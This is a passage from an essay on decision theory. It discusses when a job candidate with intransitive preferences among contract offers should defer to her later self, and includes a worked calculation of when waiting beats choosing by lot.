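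Spohn compares two cases. In one, late in the evening, a beautifully made brochure has persuaded him to book a €3,000 trip. He distrusts the brochure's effect on him, so it seems reasonable to sleep on it. In the other, he is about to walk down a street where hawkers sell trinkets for €20 that he thinks aren't worth even €5. They may talk him into buying something if he listens, so it seems reasonable to ignore them. Spohn thinks the crucial difference is whether he will be in a better or worse position to decide later. He says each person has to judge this for themselves and doesn't offer a general rule for taking it into account.

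The candidate can apply the same distinction. If Friday's conversation will give her a clearer idea of the two jobs, she should wait for it, and if she can't wait, she has good reason to sign B now. Spohn mentions a similar principle for belief, that a person's present probabilities should equal the average of the better-informed probabilities she expects to have. But if she expects to prefer B only because the dean will flatter her over dinner, she should act on her present preference and perhaps skip the dinner.

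Spohn doesn't discuss the possibility that she will get tired of the problem and pick a repair at random. Her later preferences would then be transitive, but she would be no better placed to judge the contracts, so she has no reason to defer to those preferences today. A later self isn't a better judge just because her preferences contain no violations. Savage trusted himself more after drawing up the ticket table, but Allais would have thought the table had led Savage astray.

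### When is it worth waiting?

Whether she should postpone signing depends on what she would lose by waiting. If the dean will hold all three offers until Friday without penalty, she should wait. If they lapse at five o'clock, postponing means taking D, which ranks last under every repair.

In between, she can make a rough calculation. Suppose that, on whichever ranking she eventually adopts, the best of the three contracts is worth 1 to her, the middle one 0.5, the worst 0, and D −1. If she draws lots among A, B and C now, she gets 0.5 on average, whichever repair she later makes. If she waits, there is a chance *p* that the dean withdraws the offers and leaves her with D; otherwise she gets the best contract. Waiting is then worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*, which is better than drawing lots if *p* is less than 1/4. This assumes that the extra time will let her finish the repair.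 If she is no more likely to settle the matter by Friday than by five o'clock, she should not accept any risk of losing the offers.

She can also sign now and postpone only the repair, for as long as working one out would take more effort than it is likely to be worth. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, find little evidence that violations of coherence do people much harm, or that people fail to learn to avoid the ones that do. They add that the amount of computation required can make coherence hard to achieve, as Alechina and colleagues' result on finding the smallest change would suggest. Konek reports a related point from Staffel, that the mental energy a person would use to become more coherent in one area may do more good elsewhere.

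These are good reasons to ignore a loop in one's preferences among sandwiches. They are weaker for a job that the candidate may keep for ten years, since a few evenings of thought would be little effort by comparison. They also weaken each time the conflict recurs, because until she repairs her preferences she has to keep track of everything she has turned down.
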